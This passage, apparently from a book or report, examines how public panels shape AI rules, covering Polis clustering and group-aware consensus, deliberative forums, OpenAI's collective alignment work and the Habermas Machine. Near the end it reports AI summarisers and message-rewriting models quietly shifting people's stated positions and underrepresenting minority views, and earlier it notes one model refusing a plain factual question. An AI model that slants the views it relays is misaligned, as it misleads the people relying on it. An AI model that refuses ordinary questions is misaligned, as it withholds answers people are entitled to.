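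An organiser who distrusts the routing software can keep the list of statements short, because the order hardly matters if everyone sees nearly all of them. In the conversations that Gelauff calls exhaustible, the median participant voted on 93 percent of the available statements, compared with 15 percent in open-ended ones. People with the shorter lists also cast slightly more votes in their first session, a median of 33 against 27. But somebody has to keep the list short, so control passes from the software to the people who write the seed statements and admit new ones.

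### Finding the opinion groups

To protect minorities, Huang and colleagues built the constitution from statements that did well in each of the panel's opinion groups, rather than from the most popular statements overall. Polis identifies these groups from voting records.

In the pilot, participants' votes could fill at most 14 percent of a table with 1,002 rows, one per participant, and 275 columns, one per statement. Polis fills each blank cell with the average vote on that statement. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and groups them into two to five clusters.

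Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, criticises each step. Filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. The usual mapping method, principal component analysis, isn't designed for yes-or-no answers. The clustering method can leave some people far from the centre of their group. Computer scientists have developed fairer clustering methods, but Grossi notes that almost nobody has studied which algorithms a democratic platform should use.

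Polis divided the pilot's participants into Group A, with 708 people, and Group B, with 386. Anthropic's blog post explains that the total is 1,094 instead of 1,002 because the published picture of the groups uses raw data from before the organisers removed invalid participants.

Finding two groups is weak evidence that Americans form two camps on chatbots, because the software never chooses fewer than two. The number can also depend on the order in which votes arrive, because each calculation starts from the result of the last one. Gelauff regrouped the final votes of 112 conversations without using earlier results, and the number of groups changed in 42. Neither number is necessarily better, but when an organiser reports that "the public split into three groups", the number may depend on the software as much as on people's opinions.

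### Group-aware consensus

The score that decided which statements entered the constitution is called group-aware consensus. It multiplies the agreement rates of all the groups:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $s$ is a statement and $g$ a group. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by this score and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Two invented statements show how the rule works:

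| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall support | Score | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% | 70% | 86.2% | 0.665 | No |
| Second statement | 85% | 86% | 85.4% | 0.731 | Yes |

The first statement has slightly more supporters overall, but nearly a third of Group B doesn't agree with it.

Huang and colleagues chose 95 ideas to give the constitution a familiar length, because they didn't know how well the training method would work with a different one. The number didn't depend on how much the public agreed on. The median statement scored 0.70, so the cutoff fell in a crowded part of the ranking, where small differences decide which statements get in. If the surviving statements had shared all the votes equally, each would have had about 139, including 49 from Group B. The second statement's score, which passes the cutoff by 0.008, would then have a standard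 error of about 0.05 because of who happened to vote on it.

### What the rule protects and what it removes

To score 0.723, a statement needs the agreement of at least 72.3 percent of each group, however popular it is in the other, which strongly protects each group from being outvoted. If everyone votes and all of Group A agrees, 107 people in Group B can still block the statement, although they make up less than a tenth of the whole panel.

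But it protects only minorities that the software has found. If the same 107 objectors were spread evenly over the two groups, the statement would score 0.81 and pass comfortably. Burglary victims probably don't vote alike on everything else, so they would be scattered across the groups and have no veto, however strongly they felt.

The rule also keeps disagreements out of the constitution. Participants wrote one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups to be included. Someone who read only the constitution would not learn that the panel had split on this question, though Anthropic published the voting data.

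A model trained on the public constitution still has to answer questions on which the panel disagreed. On lock-picking, for example, the constitution's principles conflict. One rules out choosing responses that help with unlawful acts, another favours going along with questions "without filter", and a third favours asking for clarification, at least when the request is unclear. Each could win broad support separately because nobody had to choose between them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

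Vague principles have an advantage under this rule because few people object to statements like "Choose the response that is most acceptable". But rewording a statement can also reveal real common ground. In a 2015 Polis conversation about whether Uber should operate in Taiwan, Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. Both sides also supported requiring liability insurance, which is specific enough to write into a law. Group-aware consensus scores don't distinguish a specific proposal like this from a platitude, so someone still has to read the statements to tell which are useful.

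### How the trained model differed

After merging similar statements, the organisers had 75 principles. Anthropic trained one model on these principles and another on the company's own constitution, keeping everything else the same.

The two models scored almost identically on language understanding (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes this difference as small, and as the only clear one its evaluations found. The public constitution emphasizes accessibility more, which may explain the result for disability.

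Some differences were less expected. The model with the public constitution matched the survey answers of every US political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, apparently because it more often declined to give political opinions. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence at length, while the other model refused to answer. Both results fit the public's emphasis on objectivity. Human raters found the models about equally helpful. The models' harm scores differed by a barely significant amount, but it is hard to tell which model did better because Huang and colleagues call the measure "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table.

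Because the training was otherwise identical, the differences must come from the two constitutions. But a public vote may not have been necessary, since one person who cared about accessibility and impartiality might have written a list with similar effects. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, and they report no test of whether participants recognised the resulting behaviour as what they had asked for. For a panel on values, such a test would have been the closest thing to a check of accuracy.

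"Collective Constitutional AI" suggests that public input could be more reflective if participants deliberated instead of only writing and voting on statements. Deliberation could change the votes, since the average participant's opinion moved by a fifth of the scale in Deliberative Polls. But the pilot had no discussion groups for comparison, so it can't show whether the new votes would have been more considered or just different.

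### Other ways to choose statements

Consensus is only one possible standard for choosing statements. Suppose 100 people vote on ten statements and the organiser can keep five. Eighty people approve only the first five statements, and the other twenty approve only the last five. A popularity count keeps the first five, so the twenty get none of the statements they approve. If the two camps form the opinion groups, group-aware consensus gives every statement a score close to zero.

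Grossi describes two alternatives. Coverage counts the people who approve at least one of the selected statements. Harmonic scoring gives each person 1 point for the first selected statement they approve, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on.

| Statements from the camp of 80 | Statements from the camp of 20 | Coverage | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 80 | 182.7 |
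| 4 | 1 | 100 | 186.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 176.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 121.7 |

Harmonic scoring selects four statements from the larger camp and one from the smaller, in proportion to their sizes. Coverage gives everyone at least one statement, but it scores every choice for the other three equally.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several rules for selecting statements, using what Americans had written about the right to protest. A "bridging" rule ranks each statement by its approval in the political group that likes it least, so it resembles group-aware consensus. Other rules guarantee some representation to any large enough group with a shared view, such as 20 people out of 100 when five statements are selected.

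On the two most contested questions, choosing the most popular statements left about as many people unrepresented as choosing at random, or more. Bridging left fewer people unrepresented and found the most widely accepted statements. The rules with guarantees generally represented the most people when there was room for only two or three statements. No rule came first on every measure. The researchers got similar results with data from a UK citizens' assembly. All of these results come from reanalysing existing votes, and no panel has yet used the selections in a live process.

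Proportional selection looks clearly better for a summary that a panel will discuss, since it would show everyone both the locksmith's view and the victims' view. The choice is harder for a constitution, because a proportional list might contain both "explain how to pick locks" and "refuse to explain how to pick locks", and a model can't do both. The list would at least show where the panel had disagreed, so the developer would have to resolve the conflict openly. Group-aware consensus hides the conflict, so it gets resolved during training instead.

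### Other exercises and the use of their results

The protest data came from Remesh, a platform on which people answer a question in their own words and then vote on a few other people's answers. CIP has used Remesh for its Global Dialogues, in which people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI. The hub uses a model to predict how each person would have voted on the remaining answers, based on the wording of the answers and the votes already cast. This gives the hub an even larger role than in Polis. The predictions may be more accurate than Polis's averages, but Grossi's objection still applies, since participants never agreed to the opinions that the model attributes to them.

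The Anthropic pilot was part of Alignment Assemblies, a programme CIP created in 2023 to work out how the public could help shape AI. Taiwan's digital ministry also worked with CIP on alignment assemblies. In 2024 it brought together about 450 citizens to discuss AI and the reliability of online information. They met in small groups by video, so the topology was closer to a Deliberative Poll's than to Polis's.

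Anthropic built the pilot's two models for research, but it also added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to the constitution for its released Claude 3 models, and credited the pilot as the source. One of the 75 principles in the public constitution is about disability. It was included because of the public vote, but Anthropic chose which principle to use in Claude 3.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a new constitution that mainly explains why it wants its models to behave in certain ways. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expects the document to keep evolving, so the public could still contribute to it. But voting on single statements is poorly suited to a constitution that consists largely of reasons. Polis limits each statement to 140 characters, so the locksmith could say that the chatbot should explain but would have little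 room to say why.

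## AI pilots where people talk in small groups or answer alone

Some panels on AI meet in small groups, where people can explain themselves at more length than on Polis. In such a group, the locksmith could describe how burglars work and answer questions. In other exercises, each person judges a chatbot's answers alone, without learning what anyone else thinks.

### Forty-five seconds at a time

Several of the small-group forums on AI took place on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video-call system built for Deliberative Polls. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, who helped design the platform, report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025.

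A room usually holds 8 to 15 people and has no moderator. Each person's microphone is off until they click a button to speak. Anyone who clicks while someone else is speaking joins a queue that the whole room can see. A turn normally lasts up to 45 seconds, and the speaker can then rejoin the back of the queue. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock.

The queue prevents long speeches, but it doesn't equalise speaking time. If only two people in a room of ten keep clicking the button, they will alternate and the other eight won't speak. The designers also considered a weighted queue, which was slightly more equitable but harder for participants to understand. Early tests favoured the open queue.

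The platform shows a private message to anyone who hasn't spoken for about three minutes, inviting them to speak. If the whole room is silent for 20 seconds, everyone sees one. A human facilitator would have to single out the quiet person in front of the group.

Even so, each person gets few turns. In a one-hour session, instructions take about 5 minutes and writing questions for experts takes another 15, which leaves 40 minutes for discussion. If the room discusses four proposals, each gets 10 minutes, or about 13 full turns. In a room of ten, that is slightly more than one turn per person. The locksmith has time to say that burglars rarely pick locks, but if a burglary victim wants to answer her and four people are already in the queue, the answer could come three minutes later, when the conversation may have moved on.

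As in other Deliberative Polls, participants don't have to agree or vote on the proposals, and the platform doesn't summarise their views. But they vote anonymously on whether to move to the next proposal. The motion passes if at least two people, and more than half of those who respond, support it. If only three people in a room of ten respond, two of them can end the discussion, although anyone already in the queue still gets to speak.

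The organiser has more influence than any participant, because the organiser approves in advance the list of arguments for and against each proposal shown on the screen. Some prompts to quiet people also suggest the listed arguments that the group has discussed least. This could help with the lopsided arguments that Sunstein warned about, but the software can only suggest arguments from the list. If the list omits a relevant fact, such as that burglars rarely pick locks, the group will hear it only if a participant knows it and clicks the button.

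At the end of a session, each participant can submit a question for the experts. The participants in each room rank their questions, discuss improvements with the people who wrote them and choose two. Software then clusters similar questions from all the rooms and selects a representative set, sometimes using AI to write one question that covers a whole cluster. A question raised in only one room is therefore less likely to reach the experts, even if everyone would have gained from the answer.

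### Forums for companies and governments

Meta first used the platform on a very large scale in December 2022, when 7,863 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. Forums on AI followed. The table shows how long people stayed and how many were present at once, calculated from totals reported by Gelauff and colleagues.

| Forum | Countries | People assigned to a room | Scheduled hours per person | Average hours attended | Average number present |
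|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, generative AI (October 2023) | 4 | 1,602 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| Taiwan's digital ministry, AI regulation (March 2024) | 1 | 468 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 10.4 |
| Meta, AI agents (October 2024) | 5 | 911 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Industry-Wide Forum, AI agents (November 2025) | 2 | 535 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 10.3 |

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for a user. The Industry-Wide Forum involved several companies and drew participants from India and the United States.

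Participants attended only about half to two thirds of the scheduled time. Reports on these forums generally count only people who completed surveys both before and after the discussions. Dropouts could therefore distort the results, as in a Delphi study, for example if people who distrust AI were more likely to drop out of a three-hour discussion of it.

Deliberative Polls typically compare participants' changes of opinion with those of a control group that doesn't take part. This separates the effect of the event from that of outside news, such as a scandal about chatbots in the same week. But participants get a briefing, hear from experts and discuss the issue with one another, so the comparison can't show how much each of these changed their opinions.

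The format does well on diversity because the private final surveys record how many participants hold each minority view, and nobody gains influence by drafting the group's answer. The sponsor's choice of proposals is a bigger worry. A company could ask whether its agents should remember a user's preferences but not whether they should have access to the user's bank account, and no survey of the participants would reveal the omission.

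### From a table to the full assembly

Civic assemblies, unlike Deliberative Polls, ask their members to write recommendations together. In May and June 2026, residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends considering how their county government should use AI. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

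The organiser, Civic Genius, mailed 15,000 letters and selected 40 people. Of these, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final decisions, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. That article was written in partnership with Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive had addressed the assembly. Participants received $500 for about 40 hours.

Participants worked on proposals in groups of several sizes. They wrote down what they wanted to raise and discussed it with one other person before taking it to a table. The organisers planned for five tables of eight and moved people between them. On the last weekend, participants edited the draft recommendations on monitors at their tables. The organisers then put the drafts on a big screen, and everyone voted anonymously by phone.

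Starting in pairs helps people who are reluctant to speak to a group, and moving people around lets a good argument reach several tables. If the locksmith's first table ignores her, she can try again at the next. Editing is probably the weak point, because the full assembly can't have had much time to rewrite anything. With more than 50 recommendations, even four hours of voting would have left under five minutes for each. In Tu and Goel's models, a first draft keeps its influence longer when people are reluctant to change it. Two or three confident writers at a table could have gained influence this way, but nobody has published a record of who wrote what.

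A recommendation needed at least 80 percent support to pass. If all 29 people voted, that meant 24 votes, so any six people could block a recommendation. A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace an entire department failed by one vote, with 79 percent support (23 of 29 votes).

The vote was anonymous, but participants could watch the count as votes came in. Someone still undecided at 23 votes would have known the result depended on them. Late voters could also follow the majority, as players did in the colour games. Hiding the count until everyone had voted would have removed both effects.

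The high threshold loses less information here than the similar one in Collective Constitutional AI, because the final report also included recommendations with 50 to 80 percent support, labeled "broad support" (Sanford, 2026, *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*). The county council can therefore see that most of the assembly wanted to protect departments from replacement, even though that recommendation failed.

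The facilitators had a good deal of control over what the assembly discussed. One participant, Jessica Rhodes, told Sanford that facilitators steered people back to the subject when they raised other concerns. She and a few others wrote a list of environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some negotiation the facilitators agreed to attach it as a separate appendix. The facilitators had kept a subject that mattered to some members out of the main process, but a handful of people willing to do extra work also got their own text into the final report. The separate appendix at least lets readers see which recommendations came from the smaller group.

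The choice of speakers shows a conflict between keeping interested parties from steering the assembly and getting the facts right. The assembly heard from university experts, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway, but no county staff. The county said it kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Several participants objected that they were writing policy for people they couldn't question. County staff knew what the county was already doing with AI. They could also have tried to steer the assembly towards what suited them, but the company leaders who spoke had interests in the outcome too.

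Jillian Youngblood, who runs Civic Genius, noted that different groups came up with similar ideas, and took this as a sign that the ideas would have broad appeal. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems because the groups weren't independent. They had all heard the same speakers, and people had moved between tables.

Some participants said their views had changed. Hillary Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to see that AI could help with services such as translation. A few interviews can't show how common such changes were or whether they lasted. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* states that the organisation FIDE North America would both advise on the design and evaluate the process, so it would partly be judging its own work.

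In July the county council formally recognised the assembly's work, as Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*. The council had promised to receive the recommendations, which doesn't oblige it to adopt them.

### The case for a global assembly

Some advocates want assemblies to deal with much larger questions than a county's use of chatbots. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

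Landemore and Tang think that rival companies and rival governments would all do better if everyone developed the most powerful AI more slowly, but that each is afraid of slowing down alone. To hold back, each needs assurance that the others are doing the same, which requires a way to check and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply risk thresholds that the companies wrote, can't reassure a rival. Landemore and Tang argue that an assembly of ordinary people could provide that assurance.

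If so, the assembly's communication topology matters as much as its membership. Most of the people who understand the most powerful AI systems in detail work for the companies that build them. An assembly that learned about the risks mainly from those companies would have the same weakness as the evaluators, even if a fair lottery had chosen its members. A government that suspected the briefing was slanted would have no reason to trust the assembly's verdict. The assembly would need several independent sources of information, and preferably a public record of what each one told its members.

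The main criticism of such assemblies is that they cut people off from the groups in which they normally form and defend their views. People work out what they want from politics partly through unions, churches, parties and campaigns. These groups negotiate with one another year after year, and a group that loses accepts the result because it may win next time. Assembly members are chosen individually by lottery, meet with strangers for a few weekends and then go home. On the lock panel, the locksmith speaks only for herself, whereas an association of locksmiths could gather its members' experience, bargain with a victims' group and return when the company next changes its rules.

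The critics point to network links that an organiser's map of the room leaves out. They're right that those links matter, and the environmental list in Snohomish shows that people will organise around a shared interest even within a short process. But organised groups also bring leaders with an interest in steering the outcome, and random selection is partly a defence against them. The criticism seems most serious for the task that Landemore and Tang have in mind, which is witnessing a slowdown. That task requires continued monitoring, and an assembly that disbands after its report can't notice when somebody breaks the agreement.

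### A thousand people answering alone

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compares it with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All participants could read English, but they were free to explain their choices in their own language.

Participants saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, each with four responses that the researchers had generated to reflect different opinions about the best answer. They ranked the four without reading the Spec and explained why they chose that order. On the lock question, for instance, they might have ranked an explanation, a question about motives, a refusal and an explanation with a warning. They also rated criteria for a good response and could write their own.

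Participants can't sway or learn from one another, just as when everyone on the lock panel fills in a form alone. They receive no summary, so information flows only to OpenAI. The company chose the requests, generated the responses and wrote the first set of criteria.

To find where the public disagreed with the Spec, the researchers had an AI model rank the same responses by applying the Spec's text. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure measures agreement with how one model applied the Spec, and OpenAI warns that another model might apply it differently.

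The researchers then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the first, an AI model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

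Selecting changes by their effect on overall agreement can work against minorities. Suppose a change raises agreement from 70 to 80 percent among nine tenths of participants and lowers it from 80 to 50 percent among the rest. Average agreement rises from 71 to 77 percent, so the change looks like an improvement. Selecting by group-aware consensus would be much more likely to rule it out, if the software had identified the minority as a group.

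### How the written criteria were combined

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) went back to the criteria that the same participants had rated and written. Each participant rated six ready-made criteria for each request, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants also wrote their own criteria, which no other participant saw, so only the writer rated them.

The full collection keeps about 15 criteria per request, including those that conflict. A response earns points for each criterion it meets:

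$$\text{points} = \bar{r}\,n^{1/4}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the criterion's average rating and $n$ is the number of people who rated it. The total is then divided by the highest possible total.

The fourth root strongly limits how much the number of raters matters. If sixteen people rate a ready-made criterion at 5 on average, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. If the locksmith alone writes "mention that burglars rarely pick locks" and gives it a 10, that is also worth 10 points. This protects unusual knowledge, but someone who writes three criteria and gives each a 10 contributes 30 points. Participants who write a lot therefore gain influence, as talkative people do in a discussion, even though nobody hears them.

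A second, shorter collection has at most four criteria per request. An AI model merges similar criteria, with human review, and highly rated ones that don't conflict are kept. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the participants' dominant views. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include the practice's Islamic context, and others wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter collection contains neither criterion, so readers can't tell from it that participants disagreed about whether to discuss religion.

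The researchers also tested whether the criteria predicted people's choices. They recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones to rank new responses to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about three quarters of the pairs of responses.

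This is one of the few accuracy checks in any of the AI pilots, and the result for new participants is especially useful because they did not help write the criteria. But predicting a person's next ranking does not show what they would think on reflection, since both rankings may be hasty. The test is also a weak measure of what the shorter collection loses. The two collections produced almost identical rankings, but all the responses were versions of the group's favourite, so a response that only a minority liked could not appear.

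### What OpenAI adopted

After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes to the Spec, postponed others and rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences but didn't adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular people.

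The caution is understandable because, as OpenAI notes, participants judged each response in isolation, without weighing, for example, erotica against children's safety. Likewise, a participant who ranks one persuasive political message has no reason to consider the effect of a million such messages. A discussion might have raised these concerns, since a single worried parent could have brought up children's safety with the group. Instead, OpenAI's reviewers raised the concerns and so also decided how much weight to give them.

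In October 2025, less than two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to generate erotica for verified adults, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*. It's hard to tell whether the participants' views influenced this. A company can have commercial reasons to do what a panel recommends, so a later change that matches the panel's recommendation is weak evidence that the panel caused it.

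OpenAI didn't ask participants whether they agreed with the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may therefore differ from what they meant. It published their responses, so others can look for minority views missing from the proposals and combine the judgements using different rules.

### Trials that compare formats

None of these AI pilots randomly assigned people to different topologies. Comparing results across pilots can't isolate the effect of topology either, because the pilots differed in almost everything else. OpenAI's participants ranked responses to specific requests, while Snohomish residents wrote rules for a county government. If one group had been more cautious about AI, the cause could have been the discussion, the question or the people.

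The closest relevant trial, in Finland, covered questions such as drug policy and fuel taxes. Gelauff and colleagues describe how researchers randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by ordinary video call, or to meet on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. A later trial in Nepal, which compared in-person meetings with an audio-only version of the platform, had mostly consistent results.

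These results suggest that a queue, a timer and a list of arguments can replace a human moderator without much effect on how far opinions move. They don't show whether the same people did the persuading. All three Finnish formats used small groups, so the trial can't show what would have happened if some people had answered alone.

A Norwegian study by Arnesen and others compared two groups that deliberated in the same way on different topics, one of which was the use of AI in public services. Each group could serve as a control for the other, so the design can show whether taking part changed people's views about AI. It can't show whether another arrangement would have changed them differently.

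The Stanford platform contains one small randomised experiment on who gets heard. It randomly skips some of its prompts to quiet participants, so the designers can compare moments when a prompt appeared with those when it was skipped and see whether prompts get quiet people to speak. Testing whether hearing from them changes what the others think would take a larger trial, with prompts switched off in whole rooms.

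## AI systems as mediators and delegates in a panel

Small tables, speaking queues and voting cards exist partly because people can take in only a limited amount of information. If a thousand panelists each write 65 words on the lock question, they produce 65,000 words, more than any facilitator could absorb between two rounds. An AI model can read all of it in seconds and reply to each person separately, so a panel arranged as a star no longer has to be small or rely on medians and vote counts.

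Using one model in place of many facilitators also concentrates power. A facilitator who plays down the burglary victims' objection misleads one table, but a model that does the same misleads every panelist who reads its summaries. A model can also slant its summaries without anyone intending it, whereas Delphi experimenters had to falsify their feedback deliberately to steer a panel.

### How the Habermas Machine works

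The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people in Britain, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the process takes about 15 minutes:

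1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion, usually with reasons, which goes only to the machine.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from those opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts, from what each person wrote, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the drafting and predicting to produce several winners.
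5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the chosen statement. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. Everyone says whether they prefer the original statement or the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others wins, and a further rule covers cases where none does.

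The communication network is a pure star, since the participants never hear one another directly. The hub also controls the ballot, because the predicted votes determine which statements people vote on. If the smaller model wrongly predicts that a burglary victim would dislike the statement she would have ranked first, she may never see it.

### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 people took part in the research. The main comparisons were as follows.

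| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's statement against a human mediator's | 439 | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| Revised statement against the original | 1,692 | 64–68% preferred the revised one |
| Revision using critiques against revision without them | 245 | Groups ranked the version using critiques higher |
| Reading one another's opinions, with no mediator | 372 | Agreement didn't change |
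| Representative online assembly | 200 | Agreement rose, as in the main experiments |

The human mediators were ordinary participants drawn at random from their groups. They had training and could earn a large bonus, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The preference for the machine's statements was modest, at 56 to 44, and its practical advantage is probably speed, since the human mediators needed several minutes for each statement.

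Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. In the three main sets of groups, the score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

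Exposure to other views wasn't enough to produce this shift, since it didn't appear in the groups that only read one another's opinions. The AI mediator may not have been essential either, because in an exploratory analysis, opinions converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement had won. The cause may be a shared text that people can endorse, whether a person or an AI writes it.

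### What happened to minority views

The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and placed it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The average minority made up 29 percent of its group, and the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29. This rose to 0.36 after the critiques, apparently because dissenters used them to push back and the machine revised the statements in response.

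This is good evidence that the machine doesn't simply side with the majority. It is weaker evidence about whether the statements include the minority's reasons, because the line measures only how far a text leans each way. A statement such as "Most of us favour explaining, though some have safety concerns" could score well while leaving out everything the burglary victims wrote. Outside raters found no clear difference between the machine and the human mediators in how well their statements included the minority view.

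People's own opinions still drifted towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

In the assembly, all the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that opinions shifted in a common direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, for instance, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. Separate groups might reach similar conclusions because the same arguments persuade most people, or because the same model wrote all their statements. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups shifted more when their statements leaned more towards "agree". The estimated effect was in that direction but wasn't statistically significant, so it neither establishes a bias nor rules one out.

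### Limits and criticism of the machine

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If four people wrongly believe that most burglars pick locks, the group statement may well include that claim. The assembly had no experts to correct such errors.

Its developers have since described further problems. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, so their preferences would count for less in the simulated vote. Participants could also exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement towards their own views. In a very large group, a machine built to win endorsement might produce a short, bland statement, and nobody could easily check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions included views that no one had expressed.

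The developers suggest that the machine work in stages, writing one statement for each of 100 tables of ten people, combining those into ten statements, and then combining the ten into one. Participants could inspect the text at each stage, but small losses in a minority's weight would compound. If each of the three stages kept 80 percent of a minority's proper weight, a minority of 30 percent would have a weight of about 15 percent in the final statement.

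*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that the Schulze method readily overrides a minority to satisfy a slight majority. Suppose eleven of the twenty lock panelists slightly prefer "always explain" to "explain after asking why", while the other nine find the first unacceptable and the second tolerable. "Always explain" wins by eleven to nine, although all twenty could have tolerated the alternative. Group-aware consensus would probably have rejected "always explain" if the software had identified the nine as a group. The measured weight of 0.36 suggests that this was uncommon in the experiments, but it is an average, so it doesn't rule out that particular minorities were overridden.

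Other critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises several who argue that a system built to maximise endorsement can produce a shallow consensus and hide conflicts of values. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for testing the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. This defence is reasonable when the statement is a record of the discussion, but weaker when a developer uses it to train a model, because the developer then needs a decision on what the model should do about the lock question.

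An AI mediator might also change who joins the panel. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This would be a bigger problem for a panel about AI than for most panels, because it could keep away some of the people whose views the organiser most needs.

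### Whether AI summaries represent each participant

Many organisers will ask a general-purpose model for a summary, without the machine's special training or simulated vote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models summarise samples of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then gave a summary four ratings from 1 to 5, for how well it represented their opinion and for how informative, neutral and suitable for policymaking it was.

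The researchers used these ratings to train an automatic judge, which then scored summaries by 18 models. The summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions, and the order in which the models received the opinions also affected the results. This order effect is a small form of capture, because it gives opinions influence based on their place in the sequence rather than the reasons behind them. It is unusually easy to detect because an organiser can shuffle the opinions and run the model again, which isn't possible with a human note-taker.

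The finding about minorities depends on the automatic judge, whose scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings. That is much better than the best general-purpose model's correlation of about 0.20, but too low to settle whether a summary was fair to one particular person. The raters also hadn't contributed to the summaries. Their ratings show whether a summary covered opinions like theirs, whereas a panelist would want to know whether it covered what she herself had said.

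### A slant in the messages themselves

A model can also change what people seem to think when it passes on their words. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to improve or draft social media posts on contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The models still shifted the posts' positions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. The direction of these shifts was largely similar across model families.

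Asking a model for its own opinion is an unreliable test for this bias. Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the slant they introduced, and on atheism the two pointed in opposite directions.

To study what happens when such a model sits between people, Tsirtsis and colleagues extend a standard model of opinion change in which people never entirely let go of their starting views:

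$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\left[m\,x_j(t) + (1-m)\,\nu\right]$$

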